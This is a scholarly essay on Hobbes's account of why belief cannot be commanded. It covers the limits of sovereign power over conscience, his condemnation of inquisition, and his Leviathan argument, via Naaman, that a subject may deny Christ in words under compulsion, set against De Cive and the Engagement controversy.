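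This gives people good reason to be suspicious when a priest tells them that disobeying him will keep them out of heaven, but it does not prove the priest wrong. The same suspicion applies to kings, who gain as much from a short list of necessary beliefs as the clergy do from a long one.

The two books differ on what a subject may do if he remains unpersuaded. Under the rule in *De Cive*, a man who wrongly believes that kneeling will damn him is in no danger, so his refusal is simply unjust. Under the closing argument of the *Elements*, however, nobody can expect him to do what he believes in his heart will damn him, even if he has misread the Bible.

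## Leviathan on why belief cannot be commanded and what law can still reach

In *De Cive* Hobbes had distinguished professing a faith, which he treated as an act of obedience, from believing it. In *Leviathan* he explains why a ruler can order only the profession. In chapter 42 he imagines someone asking what happens if a king or a senate forbids Christians to believe in Christ. He replies that the order would have no effect, "because belief and unbelief never follow men's commands". He calls faith a gift of God that no man can give or take away by promising rewards or threatening torture.

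Hobbes's claim that rulers cannot command belief may not be a plea for tolerance. Such a claim can mean that commanding belief is impossible, because nobody can believe to order; that it is pointless, because the ruler gains nothing by trying; or that it is wrongful, because a ruler who tries is mistreating his subjects. One of these can be true without the others. Nobody could obey a law telling old men to grow taller, but a king might find it useful as an excuse to fine them. Opening other people's letters is possible and often useful, but most people think it wrong. Hobbes argues at length that commanding belief is impossible. He says much less about whether it is wrongful, and readers looking for a defence of conscience have to rely on a few sentences in chapter 46.

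### Belief and the will

Hobbes thinks that external objects press on our sense organs, that the motion leaves images in the brain, and that thinking is a train of such images. When a man deliberates, desire and aversion alternate in him, and Hobbes calls the last of them the will. When he wonders whether something is true, opinions alternate in the same way, and the last one is his judgment. In chapter 32 Hobbes adds that our opinions are always what the things we see, hear and consider suggest to us, and so "are not effects of our will, but our will of them". For example, a man may run across a field because he thinks there is a bull in it, but he cannot stop believing this just because he would rather walk.

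Jolley (2022), in *Hobbes and Religious Freedom*, illustrates the point with an offer of a million dollars to anyone who comes to believe in the Trinity. The money gives people a motive to say they believe, and perhaps to wish they did, but it is not evidence about the Trinity.

A reward might still change belief slowly. Someone offered a million to believe a doctrine could read only books in its favour and keep company with people who held it. Jolley mentions that Jonas Proast, who later argued against John Locke on toleration, thought that the will controls belief indirectly in some such way. Hobbes knew that what people want affects what they believe. He complains in chapter 30 that powerful men find it hard to accept any doctrine that would restrain them, and learned men any that would expose their errors. So his argument shows that nobody can believe by deciding to, and that an order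 to believe cannot be obeyed in the way that an order to kneel can, but it does not show that rewards and threats never change anyone's mind.

In chapter 7, Hobbes says that because faith is trust in a speaker, it contains two opinions, one about what the man says and one about the man. If the Roman historian Livy reports that the gods once made a cow speak and we do not believe it, we distrust Livy, not the gods. Likewise, people who take the Bible for God's word, though God has not spoken to them directly, are trusting the church that told them so. A threat is a poor way to win this trust because it gives the listener no new reason to think the speaker honest.

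### Bound to obey, not bound to believe

In chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*, Hobbes applies this to laws that a ruler says he has received from God. He argues that a subject who has had no revelation cannot be sure that the ruler has had one. A miracle may astonish one man and not another, holiness can be faked, and good fortune usually has natural causes. Such signs can produce firmer or weaker belief, but never certainty. Hobbes thinks it is easier to settle whether the subject must obey. If the law does not contradict the law of nature, meaning the moral rules that reason discovers, and the subject has undertaken to obey, then his own act binds him, "bound I say to obey it, but not bound to believe it". The Israelites at Sinai did not hear what God told Moses, but they were bound to obey whatever Moses reported because they had promised to.

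Hobbes makes an exception for a subject who has a "certain and assured revelation particularly to himself". Holden (2018), in *Hobbes on the Authority of Scripture*, considers this a theoretical concession, because Hobbes was so sceptical of people who said God had spoken to them. The exception also gives the enthusiast little protection, since Hobbes says in chapter 40 that a sovereign may punish anyone who sets his "private spirit" against the laws, as Abraham could in his own family.

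It follows, as Holden points out, that people do not owe belief even to God. Hobbes calls faith a gift and "not a duty that we exhibit to God", and says that unbelief breaks none of God's laws, although it rejects all of them except the laws of nature. This fits awkwardly with his view that nobody can be saved without believing that Jesus is the Christ. The two positions are consistent if God condemns unbelievers for their other sins, which he would have forgiven had they believed, and in chapter 43 Hobbes does call the remission of sins the reward of faith. But in *De Cive* he had described apostasy as treason against God, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that faith is a gift and not a duty.

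In chapter 40, Hobbes says that subjects must follow the law in the outward acts and profession of religion, but that their inward thoughts do not "fall under obligation", because human governors cannot observe thoughts and because thoughts are not voluntary. In the *Elements* he had relied on the difficulty of observing thoughts, which would disappear if someone found a reliable way to read minds. The argument that thoughts are not voluntary is stronger, because even a ruler who could see his subjects' thoughts could not change them by command. Both reasons support the claim that commanding belief is impossible or pointless, but neither implies that a ruler wrongs anyone by trying.

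Two texts seemed to contradict Hobbes's position. One is Paul's phrase about bringing thoughts into captivity, which preachers cited when demanding that people believe what they could not understand. Hobbes explains in chapter 32 that the phrase refers to captivity of the will. We "captivate" our understanding when we refrain from contradiction, speak as lawful authority commands and live accordingly. So a sovereign who announces that God has spoken to him can oblige a subject not to show disbelief by word or act, but not to think anything except what the subject's own reason persuades him of. Subjects owe neither belief nor obedience to a man without authority who makes the same announcement.

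In chapter 17, Hobbes says that people who form a commonwealth submit to the sovereign "their judgements to his judgement". Jolley argues that they promise not to challenge the sovereign's view and, if required, to repeat it in public, but not to believe it. He compares the subject to a client whose lawyer defends him with an argument too technical for him to follow. The client authorizes the argument without believing it. Many subjects, unlike Jolley's client, understood the official doctrine and thought it false. The comparison can be extended to them, because a client may think that his lawyer has misread the statute and still be bound by what the lawyer said for him in court. Hobbes later told Bishop John Bramhall, one of his most persistent critics, that "to obey is one thing, to believe is another".

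This also explains why Hobbes changed his position on conscience. In the *Elements* he had accepted the maxim that whatever a man does against his conscience is sin. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* he lists it among the doctrines that weaken a commonwealth. He says it is true of people who live under no civil law, but a subject has agreed to let the law guide him as a "public conscience". Hobbes needed the change because, if nobody can adopt an opinion at will, a subject who thinks kneeling sinful cannot literally make the sovereign's contrary judgment his own, as the *Elements* had supposed he could, and can only act on it.

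Holden applies the distinction between belief and profession to Hobbes himself. In chapter 43, Hobbes says his proofs from Scripture should convince anyone who knows, believes or merely grants that Scripture is the word of God. He never says which of these he does. Holden concludes that Hobbes revered God but did not think the Bible was a revelation, and used its language because English law and custom made that the proper way to express reverence. Hobbes's silence is weak evidence for this conclusion. But a plain statement of belief would not have been much better evidence of his views, since on his own theory a good subject says what the law requires.

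### Thought is free

Hobbes gives his fullest example in chapter 37, on miracles. He imagines a priest who speaks certain words over a piece of bread and announces that God has made it "a god, or a man, or both", though it looks the same as before. Hobbes says that nobody has reason to believe this, or to fear the priest, before asking the sovereign, who is God's lieutenant. If the sovereign says that it has happened, the subject must not contradict him. Yet a private man "has always the liberty, because thought is free", to believe or disbelieve in his heart. Hobbes advises him to consider who stands to gain from people believing in the miracle, and to guess from that whether it is a miracle or a lie. But when men confess their faith, private reason must submit to public reason.

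The German jurist Carl Schmitt later thought that this liberty to judge miracles privately was fatal to Hobbes's state. It certainly allows the subject to examine the official story and conclude that his bishop is a fraud. But Hobbes's only reason for the liberty is that thought is free, which restates his claim that nobody can command it. He does not say that a sovereign who demanded belief in the miracle would be mistreating the subject.

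Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of opposition to motion, and Jolley suggests that a man's beliefs are free in this sense because obstacles such as torture cannot redirect them. If so, a censor threatens this freedom more than a torturer does, because the censor can keep from a subject the things that would have changed his mind.

### What the sovereign can teach

In chapter 18, Hobbes gives the sovereign the power to judge which doctrines favour peace, decide who may speak to crowds and on what subjects, and appoint people to examine all books before publication. He reasons that "the actions of men proceed from their opinions", so governing what people do requires governing what they think. He grants that in matters of doctrine only truth should count, but denies that a doctrine contrary to peace can be true.

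In chapter 30 Hobbes turns this power into a duty, and argues that force cannot replace it. A law against rebellion binds only people who already know that they ought to keep their covenants. Others will see punishment as an act of war and fight back as soon as they think they are strong enough. So the sovereign must have people taught the grounds of his authority. Hobbes wants regular days for this, like the Jewish Sabbath, when people stop work and assemble to hear their duties explained. He thinks most people are too busy earning a living or enjoying themselves to think these matters through, so they take their opinions from preachers and from neighbours who talk well. The preachers take theirs from the universities. Hobbes concludes that the instruction of the people depends wholly on teaching the young correctly at university. He declines to say whether he is offering to teach the universities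 himself, but says that anyone who sees what he is doing can tell what he thinks.

Hobbes expected the teaching to work. He thought the minds of common people were "like clean paper" unless powerful men had made them dependent or learned men had already scribbled on them. He argued that if the clergy had brought millions to believe that one body can be in innumerable places at once, which is against reason, a sovereign could surely get them to accept something reasonable.

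All this is hard to reconcile with the statement that no man can give faith or take it away. Hobbes answers that God usually gives faith by natural means. Faith comes by hearing, and God arranges the many accidents that bring a person within hearing of a particular teacher. In chapter 29 Hobbes lists the means as "education, discipline, correction, and other natural ways". In chapter 43 he compares the church to a school, where the master causes learning in the pupils who profit, though learning is still God's gift and some pupils do not profit.

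A king who appoints the schoolmasters therefore has a good deal of influence over the gift of faith. Hobbes asks why nearly everyone in Christian countries believes, or at least professes, that Scripture is the word of God, while hardly anyone does elsewhere, and the only cause he can think of is what people are taught from infancy. Suppose a patient king wants to be rid of Christianity. Without forbidding anyone to believe in Christ, he can refuse to license Christian preachers or books, staff the universities with men who think as he does, and wait sixty years. The old people will die as Christians, since Hobbes is right that menaces cannot take their faith away, but few of their grandchildren will ever have been Christians.

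Teaching works least well on the people who worried Hobbes most. An adult who is already sure that a ceremony will damn him lacks the "clean paper" mind that Hobbes thought ready for public teaching, and he distrusts the preacher for being official. The sovereign can stop him from persuading others, but may have to tolerate his beliefs for the rest of his life.

### Worship in public and in secret

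In chapter 31 Hobbes defines honour as an inward opinion of someone's power and goodness, and worship as the words and actions that show it. By these definitions, nobody can stop a Christian from honouring God, but the law can reach worship because it is outward. Jolley, following a remark of Bramhall's, attributes to Hobbes the view that true worship is nothing but inward belief, so that Christians always have the power to worship as they see fit. Hobbes does not use the word "worship" that way, at least in this chapter.

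Hobbes thinks that public worship, which the commonwealth performs as one person, must be uniform, and that a commonwealth which permits many kinds has no religion of its own. Because most gestures mean only what people agree they mean, he lets the sovereign decide by law which ones count as signs of honour, whereas Persons had left this to custom. But some acts are naturally signs of contempt, the kind people would be ashamed to do in front of anyone they revered, and no human power can make them part of divine worship. This is another limit on what the sovereign is able to do, and it would not have helped the English parishioner, who objected to kneeling.

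Hobbes says that private worship is "in secret free", but that the law or public opinion always restrains it in the sight of others. He seems to mean that nobody interferes because nobody is watching. A Catholic who says his rosary behind a locked door is free until a servant sees him, and nothing in the chapter forbids the sovereign to punish him then. The Catholic also gives up what Hobbes considers most acceptable in honouring God, which is getting others to honour him too. For that reason, Hobbes thinks reason tells us to worship God especially in public.

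### Inquisition and the law of nature

Chapter 46 is the only chapter where Hobbes clearly says that a ruler can do wrong in this area. He counts it as an error of bad philosophy to extend the law, which is a rule for actions, to "the very thoughts and consciences of men, by examination and inquisition", even though their speech and conduct conform. Such questioning either punishes people for answering truthfully or frightens them into lying. A magistrate may ask a man applying for a teaching post whether he will preach certain doctrines, and refuse him the post if he will not. But forcing a man to accuse himself of opinions, when his actions are lawful, is "against the law of nature".

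Hobbes condemns inquisition into people's beliefs, which rulers can carry out and have often found useful. This also seems to conflict with his other advice, since he objects to making people lie about their beliefs yet expects subjects to profess whatever the law prescribes. The difference may be in the purpose of the words. When a parish recites a creed by order, each person's recital shows that he obeys. An inquisitor wants to know what one man thinks and will hurt him if the answer is wrong. This forces him to give evidence against himself, which Hobbes never thought anyone had covenanted to do.

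Hobbes considers the practice especially bad in churches that threaten people with eternal torment for dying in a false opinion. Although he deeply distrusted private judgment, he concedes that when an error is that dangerous, a man's natural care of himself compels him to risk his soul on his own judgment rather than on that of someone "unconcerned in his damnation".

Hobbes's premises support a broader argument that he does not make. If belief cannot be a duty, an unbeliever who obeys outwardly has broken no law, and in *Of Civil Laws* Hobbes says that punishing the innocent is against the law of nature. A ruler who punished people merely for what they thought would therefore be doing wrong, partly because belief cannot be commanded. But the ruler could easily avoid this charge by forbidding and punishing some outward sign of the belief. Hobbes allows a civil sovereign to punish people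 who teach even true philosophy against the law. He mentions the antipodes and the motion of the earth, and complains only that churchmen had usurped the power to punish writers who discussed them.

Whether the subject has a right to his inward freedom depends on what a right is. In chapter 26 Hobbes defines it as the liberty that the civil law leaves us. Since no law can oblige anyone to believe, every subject has a right to his own beliefs in this sense. More usually, a right means a claim that other people must respect, and Jolley is correct that Hobbes's subject has a power to believe but no such claim. The law of nature does forbid the sovereign to conduct inquisitions, but he answers only to God if he breaks it. A subject does no wrong by refusing to incriminate himself when questioned. He cannot accuse the sovereign of injuring him by asking, because he has authorized everything the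 sovereign does, so he is protected mostly by the sovereign's inability to reach his mind.

The rule against inquisition protects only people who already conform. In the *Elements* Hobbes had excused a man for refusing to do what he believed in his heart would damn him. In chapter 46 of *Leviathan* he uses a similar argument, from the care that everyone must take of his own soul, to defend a man who says and does what the law requires but would rather not be asked what he thinks. The rule does not protect a recusant who stays home from church on Sunday, because the magistrate can fine him for his absence without asking him anything.

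## Leviathan on Naaman and denying Christ in words

The law can require a man to recite something he thinks false, even if reciting it may keep him safe from inquisitors. In chapter 42 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers the hardest case, in which a lawful prince orders Christians to say that they do not believe in Christ. Hobbes has already said that nobody can obey an order to stop believing, but he allows Christians to say the words. In *De Cive* he had held that a Christian who received that order from an infidel must refuse it and die.

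### The argument of chapter 42

Hobbes makes his case in a few crowded sentences. Its steps, in order, are these:

1. No command can remove faith, so a prince who forbids Christianity can obtain only words and gestures.
2. A profession made with the tongue is "but an external thing", one more gesture by which a subject shows obedience.
3. Elisha allowed Naaman, who believed in God in his heart, to bow before Rimmon alongside his king.
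4. Naaman's bow amounted to a denial of the true God, no less than if he had spoken one.
5. A Christian who holds firmly to Christ in his heart therefore has the same liberty to deny him in words.
6. Christ warns, however, that he will deny before his Father whoever denies him before men (Matthew 10:33).
7. But when a sovereign compels a subject to do something, and the subject does it to satisfy the law and not to follow his own mind, the act is the sovereign's.
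8. In that case the governor and the law deny Christ before men, and the subject does not.

The liberty to deny Christ aloud depends heavily on the claim that Naaman's bow was as much a denial as a spoken one would have been. Earlier writers who excused Naaman had usually played the bow down. Persons, for example, said that he was only doing his job by holding up the king. Hobbes instead stresses the bow's seriousness, because Elisha's permission for a mere courtesy would not help a Christian whose prince wants him to renounce Christ.

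But the worse the bow was, the harder it is to believe that Elisha permitted it. A prophet might overlook a courtier's bow and still object if his new convert proposed to tell the Syrians that the Lord was not God. Hobbes could reply that words, like most gestures, mean only what people agree they mean, so speech has no special importance. That is true, but a bow can have several explanations, and Naaman could say that he bowed because the king was leaning on his arm. An innocent explanation for saying "I do not believe in Christ" is much harder to find.

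Hobbes also describes Naaman as a subject whose sovereign compelled him. But nobody in the story threatens Naaman, and as Persons had pointed out, the king had not ordered him to show what he believed.

The warning in Matthew is awkward for Hobbes too. Christ gives it to disciples he is sending out to preach, having just told them that they will stand before governors and kings for his sake, so he had official pressure in mind. A warning that lapsed whenever a ruler applied pressure would have been of little use to them. Hobbes goes on to distinguish believers with a calling to preach from those without one, so he might have answered that Christ meant only the men he was sending. But the verse reads "whosoever", and in chapter 43 Hobbes applies another line from the same speech, about not fearing those who kill the body, to any Christian whose sovereign commands something damnable. He can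 hardly apply that line to everybody and the warning, five verses later, only to the apostles. He therefore has to answer that the denial is the sovereign's act.

### The secret Muslim

Hobbes expected readers to call this doctrine un-Christian, and he asks them to consider a Muslim subject in a Christian commonwealth, a man inwardly "of the Mahomedan religion". If the sovereign orders him to attend a Christian service on pain of death, Hobbes asks, does his conscience oblige him to die rather than go?

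Hobbes replies that if the critic says yes, he authorizes all private men to disobey their princes for the sake of their religion, "true or false". If the critic says that the Muslim ought to go, he allows himself a refusal that he denies to another man. This breaks both Christ's rule to treat others as we want them to treat us and the law of nature, which forbids us to do to others what we would not want them to do to us.

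In *Interpreting Hobbes's Moral Theory*, Lloyd (2021) takes that rule to be the core of Hobbes's moral philosophy. On her account, Hobbes thinks it contrary to reason to blame others for what we approve in ourselves. A consideration that we offer to others but will not accept from them is not really a reason, at least when it comes from us. Lloyd adds that the rule binds atheists as much as believers. Hobbes can therefore use it here without first settling whether the Christian or the Muslim has the true religion.

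The critic will want to say that this must be settled, because the Christian would be dying for a truth and the Muslim for a mistake. By the test Lloyd describes, he cannot rely on that claim, because the Muslim would say the same about his own religion and the critic would not accept it from him.

The critic can be consistent, though, if he thinks that both men should refuse. Persons, who would not have compelled a Jew to swear to the Trinity, came close to this position. Hobbes's only objection to such a critic is that he licenses disobedience. But the man who disobeys here stays away from church and lets the sovereign put him to death. Hobbes had recommended the same conduct to Christians in *De Cive*, and in the *Elements* he had thought that it sufficiently discharged a man's duty.

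The example works better against many of *Leviathan*'s actual readers. English Protestants honoured the martyrs who had refused the Mass under Mary, and many of them also wanted the law to force Catholics to attend the parish church. They could not easily explain why a Protestant should burn rather than obey a Catholic queen's law, while a Catholic should obey a Protestant king's.

Even against them, the example proves less than Hobbes needs. His question was whether a Christian may say that he does not believe in Christ, but the sovereign in the example orders the Muslim only "to be present". A critic can allow the Muslim to sit through a sermon, and a Christian to sit through another religion's services, and still hold that neither may renounce his faith aloud. To rule out that position, Hobbes has to rely on his claim that Naaman's gesture was equivalent to speech, which this critic rejects.

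Suppose instead that the sovereign orders the Muslim to recite the Christian creed as his own belief. A critic who approves of that order but praises Christians for refusing to recite a false creed is inconsistent. Persons is not, because he would not give a Jew such an order or advise anyone to obey one. The example can show that a critic has a double standard, but not that a Christian who denies Christ in words is innocent.

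### Whether the denial belongs to the sovereign

Hobbes's claim that a compelled denial is the sovereign's act applies the theory of representation he sets out in chapter 16. In his terms, an actor speaks or acts for another person, the author, who gives him authority and owns what he does. If the author orders the actor to do something against the law of nature, and the actor has already covenanted to obey him, then "not he, but the author breaketh the law of nature". The actor would break that law himself by refusing, since it requires people to keep their covenants. By this rule, a clerk who has covenanted to obey a merchant does nothing wrong when he writes a letter at the merchant's dictation to cheat a widow.

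The subject who denies Christ seems to be in the clerk's position. In the next two chapters, however, Hobbes reverses the roles, making the sovereign the actor and his subjects the authors. They authorize all his actions and judgments "in the same manner as if they were his own", which is why they cannot accuse him of injustice. Ordering a Christian to deny Christ is one of the sovereign's actions. If the denial belongs to the king because he commanded it, and the command belongs to the subject because he authorized the king, the denial appears to belong to the subject after all.

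Hobbes does not raise this difficulty, but he could answer it from the wording of chapter 16. The author takes over the fault only if he gave the order and the actor had covenanted to obey him. A king gives orders to subjects who have covenanted to obey him, so their fault can pass to him. It cannot pass back to them, because they do not give him orders and, Hobbes insists, he makes no covenant with them.

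Hobbes needs some limit of this kind anyway, because he says that sovereigns can commit "iniquity" although they cannot do their subjects an injustice. His example in chapter 21 is King David, who had Uriah killed. This wronged God but did Uriah no injury, because Uriah had authorized David. If authorizing a king made his subjects share his sins, Uriah would have been partly to blame for his own murder.

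A more serious objection is that the rule excuses too much. Hobbes does not restrict it to people who act from fear, or to words and gestures. A soldier who burns a village on the king's orders could invoke it just as a Christian who denies Christ could. If a covenant of obedience moves the fault to the person who commands, then no commanded act can damn the person who performs it. Yet Hobbes warns in chapter 43 that it would be madness to obey a human command if doing so meant eternal death. This warning would be pointless if the rule applied to every command, but Hobbes does not apply it that widely. In chapter 45 he says that a pastor who worships an idol out of fear sins, even if he does so at his king's command.

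In chapter 42 Hobbes also adds a condition that he had not stated in chapter 16. The subject must act to satisfy the law of his country and not to express his own mind. Two neighbours might obey the same order to deny Christ, one of them still a believer and the other glad of the excuse because he has been losing his faith for years. By this condition the believer's denial belongs to the king and the other man's to himself. But both men had covenanted to obey, and they differ only in whether the words express what they think. That may well be the right distinction, but it has little to do with who authorized whom.

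Hobbes also cannot say that fear makes the act someone else's. In chapter 21 he argues that fear and liberty are compatible. A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does so willingly, and people who obey the law from fear could have disobeyed it. Hobbes relies on this view when he holds that a conquered people who promise obedience in return for their lives are bound by the promise, and that their conqueror is thereafter their lawful sovereign. If acts done in terror were not the acts of those who did them, such promises would bind nobody. By the same standard, a Christian who denies Christ to escape execution acts voluntarily.

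Hobbes could have said that the denial is the Christian's own act but that he has a good excuse. In chapter 27 he says that a man who breaks a law in terror of immediate death is totally excused, because no law can oblige him to give up his own preservation. This would be a more natural way to defend Naaman's liberty, but it is a weaker answer to the warning in Matthew. Christ tells his disciples there to fear God's punishment more than death, and a man who offers his fear of death as an excuse admits that he feared death more.

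### Worship under terror

Hobbes has a better defence in chapter 45, where he discusses idolatry. He says that anyone who voluntarily prays to a king for fair weather, or for something else that only God can give, worships the king as a god and is an idolater. But if the king forces him to do it "by the terror of death, or other great corporal punishment", he is not an idolater. His prayer then shows only that he wants to save himself from death or a miserable life, not that he inwardly honours the king as a god, so it is not worship and cannot be idolatry.

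This defence is easy to apply to speech, and it does not depend on a theory of authorship. When kidnappers make a hostage read out a statement praising them, nobody who knows the circumstances takes it as her opinion. Nor is she lying in the ordinary sense, because she is hardly inviting anyone to believe her. Similarly, if everyone in the square can see the magistrate's guards, a Christian who says he does not believe in Christ gives the crowd little reason to think he has stopped believing. Hobbes adds that onlookers can infer only that such a man acts from fear, "and that it is not his act, but the act of his sovereign". The claim that the act is the sovereign's makes more sense here than it did in chapter 42, because the sovereign chose the words and the threat, so the words are evidence about the sovereign.

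Such a defence also explains why Peter's denials were wrong without condemning Naaman. Peter told a servant girl and some bystanders in the high priest's courtyard that he did not know Jesus. No law required him to say it, and he hoped they would believe him.

Some of what Hobbes says in the same chapter fits this poorly. He defines worship as words and actions that show a fear of offending or a desire to please, "whether those words and actions be sincere or feigned". If feigned worship is still worship, he needs a reason why compelled worship is not. The best answer is that it depends on whether other people can tell that the worshipper has no real choice. A flatterer who kneels to a tyrant in the hope of a pension gives a false sign of honour, which may well deceive observers, but a man who kneels because a soldier is holding a sword over him gives no sign of honour.

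The severity of the threat therefore matters. Hobbes speaks of death and great bodily punishment, and observers can easily infer that someone threatened with these obeys from fear. That inference is much less certain when the penalty is small. A gentleman who attended a Protestant service when the fine for absence was twelve pence might have been avoiding the fine, or he might have liked the sermon. His neighbours could not tell which, and Persons feared that some of them would follow him. Hobbes could say that attendance which the law requires of everyone is poor evidence of what any one person believes. That is probably right, but it leaves the Catholic's motive ambiguous, whereas a man who obeys under threat of death is clearly afraid.

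The same reasoning causes some trouble for the national church Hobbes wanted. If people who act from fear of the law are not worshipping, then a parish that attends church only because the law compels it is not worshipping God. Hobbes can reply that in public worship the commonwealth honours God as one person, and that the sovereign's law is itself the sign of honour. But then full attendance at church would show only that the sovereign honours God.

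The hardest objection is that a compelled denial still reveals something about the speaker. Hobbes says that a man who worships under threat shows his desire to live. A crowd that watches a Christian save himself by denying Christ may reasonably conclude that he fears the magistrate more than he fears Christ, even if it does not think he has become a pagan. In the speech Hobbes quotes, Christ had told his disciples not to have that fear. The sign argument is a good reply to the charge of unbelief, but it does not clear the Christian of cowardice, and Hobbes comes close to admitting this in chapter 45. He says that an unlearned man who worships an idol on pain of death, while detesting it in his heart, "doth well", but that if he had the fortitude to die instead, "he should do better".

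### Naaman's licence under an infidel sovereign

At the end of chapter 43, Hobbes uses these results to reconcile obedience to God with obedience to the sovereign. He first considers a Christian king, who allows the belief that Jesus is the Christ and so leaves his subjects all the faith they need for salvation. The king may deduce false doctrines from this belief and order people to teach them. Hobbes answers with Paul's assurance that God will save a builder who used hay and stubble. If God will save the king who made the mistake, he will more surely save the pastor who teaches it at the king's command, and more surely still the layman who merely believes his lawful teacher.

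Hobbes then asks who should judge whether the king is mistaken. He rejects leaving the judgment to a private man whose own obedience is in question. Appealing to the pope or an apostle would not help either, since Paul once opposed Peter to his face and at least one of them must have been wrong. Hobbes concludes that the laws of God and the laws of a Christian commonwealth cannot contradict each other.

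Hobbes holds that subjects who resist an infidel sovereign sin against the law of nature. But their faith is "internal and invisible", so they have the same licence as Naaman and do not have to risk their lives for it. Hobbes treats this as a permission, and says that Christians who do put themselves in danger should look for their reward in heaven and not complain of their sovereign, much less make war on him.

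Hobbes then asks what infidel king would be so unreasonable as to persecute a subject who expects to obey Christ only after the present world has burned, and who meanwhile thinks himself bound to obey the king's laws. Several Roman emperors had persecuted Christians for refusing to sacrifice. But Hobbes's Christian would have sacrificed when told to, so an emperor who cared only about obedience would have had no reason to kill him.

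The promise of a heavenly reward is hard to reconcile with Hobbes's rule that a subject acts unjustly if he disobeys a command he could obey without losing eternal life. If Naaman's licence allows a Christian to deny Christ in words without losing eternal life, then a Christian who refuses an order to do so acts unjustly. It is then unclear why God would reward him, or why he would "do better", as Hobbes says in chapter 45.

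One possible answer is that a man who refuses and willingly accepts death has given the sovereign everything he owes. Hobbes had argued something like this in the *Elements*, but he does not repeat the argument in *Leviathan*. He may instead have thought that such courage deserves a reward even when the law does not allow it. As the text stands, a Christian under an infidel king may safely comply. If he refuses, he breaks the rule of obedience but can still hope that God will honour him for it.

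### Why Hobbes changed his advice

In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes told such a Christian to follow a church in matters of worship and to accept martyrdom if the prince commanded otherwise. He accused people who found martyrdom too hard to accept of feigning their faith. In *Leviathan* he drops the advice to follow a church and makes martyrdom optional. He repeats the accusation when warning Christians who have refused a command not to complain of their sovereign or fight him, so it no longer applies to a frightened believer who simply obeys the king. Hobbes does not remark on the change in either chapter.

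The theory of authorization, new in 1651, may have made it easier for Hobbes to excuse a Christian's compelled denial of Christ, but it does not explain why he began to want to. Orwin (1975) observes in *On the Sovereign Authorization* that the theory occurs only in *Leviathan*. It let Hobbes say that a subject's denial "is not his, but his sovereign's". But he did not need it to move blame from a subject to his ruler. In chapter 12 of *De Cive*, he had already argued that a subject may, without sinning himself, do at his sovereign's command something he believes to be a sin in the sovereign. He also remarks in *De Cive*, in a passage quoted in *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes*, that when a legislator sets too small a penalty to deter a crime, the legislator is partly to blame. So Hobbes could have excused compelled denial in 1642 with ideas already in the book, but he chose to recommend martyrdom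 instead.

Others explain the passages on Naaman by events in England. After the execution of Charles I, the new republic demanded an oath called the Engagement, a promise to be "true and faithful" to the commonwealth as then established, without a king or House of Lords. According to *Hobbes and Ecclesiastical Politics in the Conjuncture of the English Revolution* (McCarthy 2023), the government demanded the oath from nearly every literate man in October 1649, and from all men over eighteen in January 1650. The historian Quentin Skinner has argued that Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* to defend the oath. The dates are consistent with this explanation. In May 1650 Hobbes's friend Robert Payne reported that Hobbes had finished thirty-seven chapters, so Hobbes probably wrote chapters 42 to 45 after the oath had become general.

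Hobbes later claimed some credit for persuading people to submit. In a 1656 reply to the mathematician John Wallis, which McCarthy quotes, he said that *Leviathan* had "framed the minds of a thousand gentlemen" to obey the present government conscientiously. According to *Hobbes smashes Cromwell*, Wallis and the royalist statesman Edward Hyde, Earl of Clarendon, both thought the book supported Oliver Cromwell. But Hobbes made his claim five years after the book appeared, while defending himself under Cromwell's rule, so it is weak evidence of why he wrote it.

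Sommerville (2003), in *Hobbes, Behemoth, Church-State Relations, and Political Obligation*, rejects Skinner's account. He finds the same fundamental principles in *Leviathan* and in *Behemoth*, Hobbes's later history of the civil war, which fiercely attacks the republic. He concludes that Hobbes did little in *Leviathan* to defend the men who had abolished the monarchy. He does think Hobbes broke with most royalists over passive obedience, the doctrine that a subject who cannot in conscience obey his king must refuse and submit to the punishment without resisting. Hobbes's advice in *De Cive* to choose martyrdom is an example of passive obedience. Hobbes gave up that doctrine when he replaced the advice with Naaman's licence, whatever he thought of the new republic.

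The argument about Naaman fits the oath poorly in any case. A royalist who swore to be faithful to the republic while wishing for a king did resemble Naaman, since his outward act did not express what he wanted. But the men who demanded the oath were Christians, and they were not asking anyone to deny Christ. The oath was also a promise about future conduct. A royalist who swore it without intending to keep it, on the ground that words are only external, would have undermined the covenants on which Hobbes thought every commonwealth depended. Anyone who wanted to justify the Engagement needed to show that people now owed the republic obedience. Hobbes argued for this without relying on Naaman, by claiming that people who accept a conqueror's protection of their lives and liberty become his subjects.

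Hobbes's own situation may also have influenced him. He was living in Catholic France among exiled royalists, some of whom thought his religious opinions scandalous, so he had good reason to dislike a rule that made Christians choose between conforming and dying. Some scholars suspect that he was an unbeliever who conformed. They point to his reported comment on a book by the Dutch philosopher Spinoza, that he "durst not write so boldly". *I Durst Not Write So Boldly* explains that Leo Strauss took this to mean that Hobbes was an atheist who hid behind insincere professions of faith, while many English-language writers on Hobbes have accepted his professions as sincere. If Strauss is right, Hobbes was less like Naaman than like the secret Muslim, who attended Christian services without Christian faith. But the argument about Naaman cannot establish this, since a sincere Christian could also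 have made it.

A better explanation is that Hobbes no longer believed that any church could give a Christian an order that conflicted with his sovereign's. Nauta lists five differences between *De Cive* and *Leviathan* on church government, all concerning the clergy. In *De Cive*, for instance, pastors receive infallibility in matters of faith by the laying on of hands, whereas in *Leviathan* the ceremony only points out who has been chosen. Nauta thinks these differences are more apparent than real, because Hobbes never let the clergy rule. But they matter more to a believer whose king is a pagan, since in *De Cive* the clergy were his only alternative to the king.

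In *Leviathan* Hobbes calls the ministers of the gospel "our schoolmasters, and not our commanders". Their precepts are good advice that only a sovereign can make law. Events in England may have encouraged this view. By the late 1640s Parliament had abolished the bishops, and the Presbyterians had failed to put a lasting system in their place. Somos (2014), in *Varieties of secularisation in English and Dutch public and international law*, quotes Hobbes's later statement that when he wrote *Leviathan* "there was no lawful church in England". Hobbes said this to show that nobody had the authority to forbid him to publish his views. If he believed it at the time, he would also have found it hard to tell a frightened Christian which church to follow.

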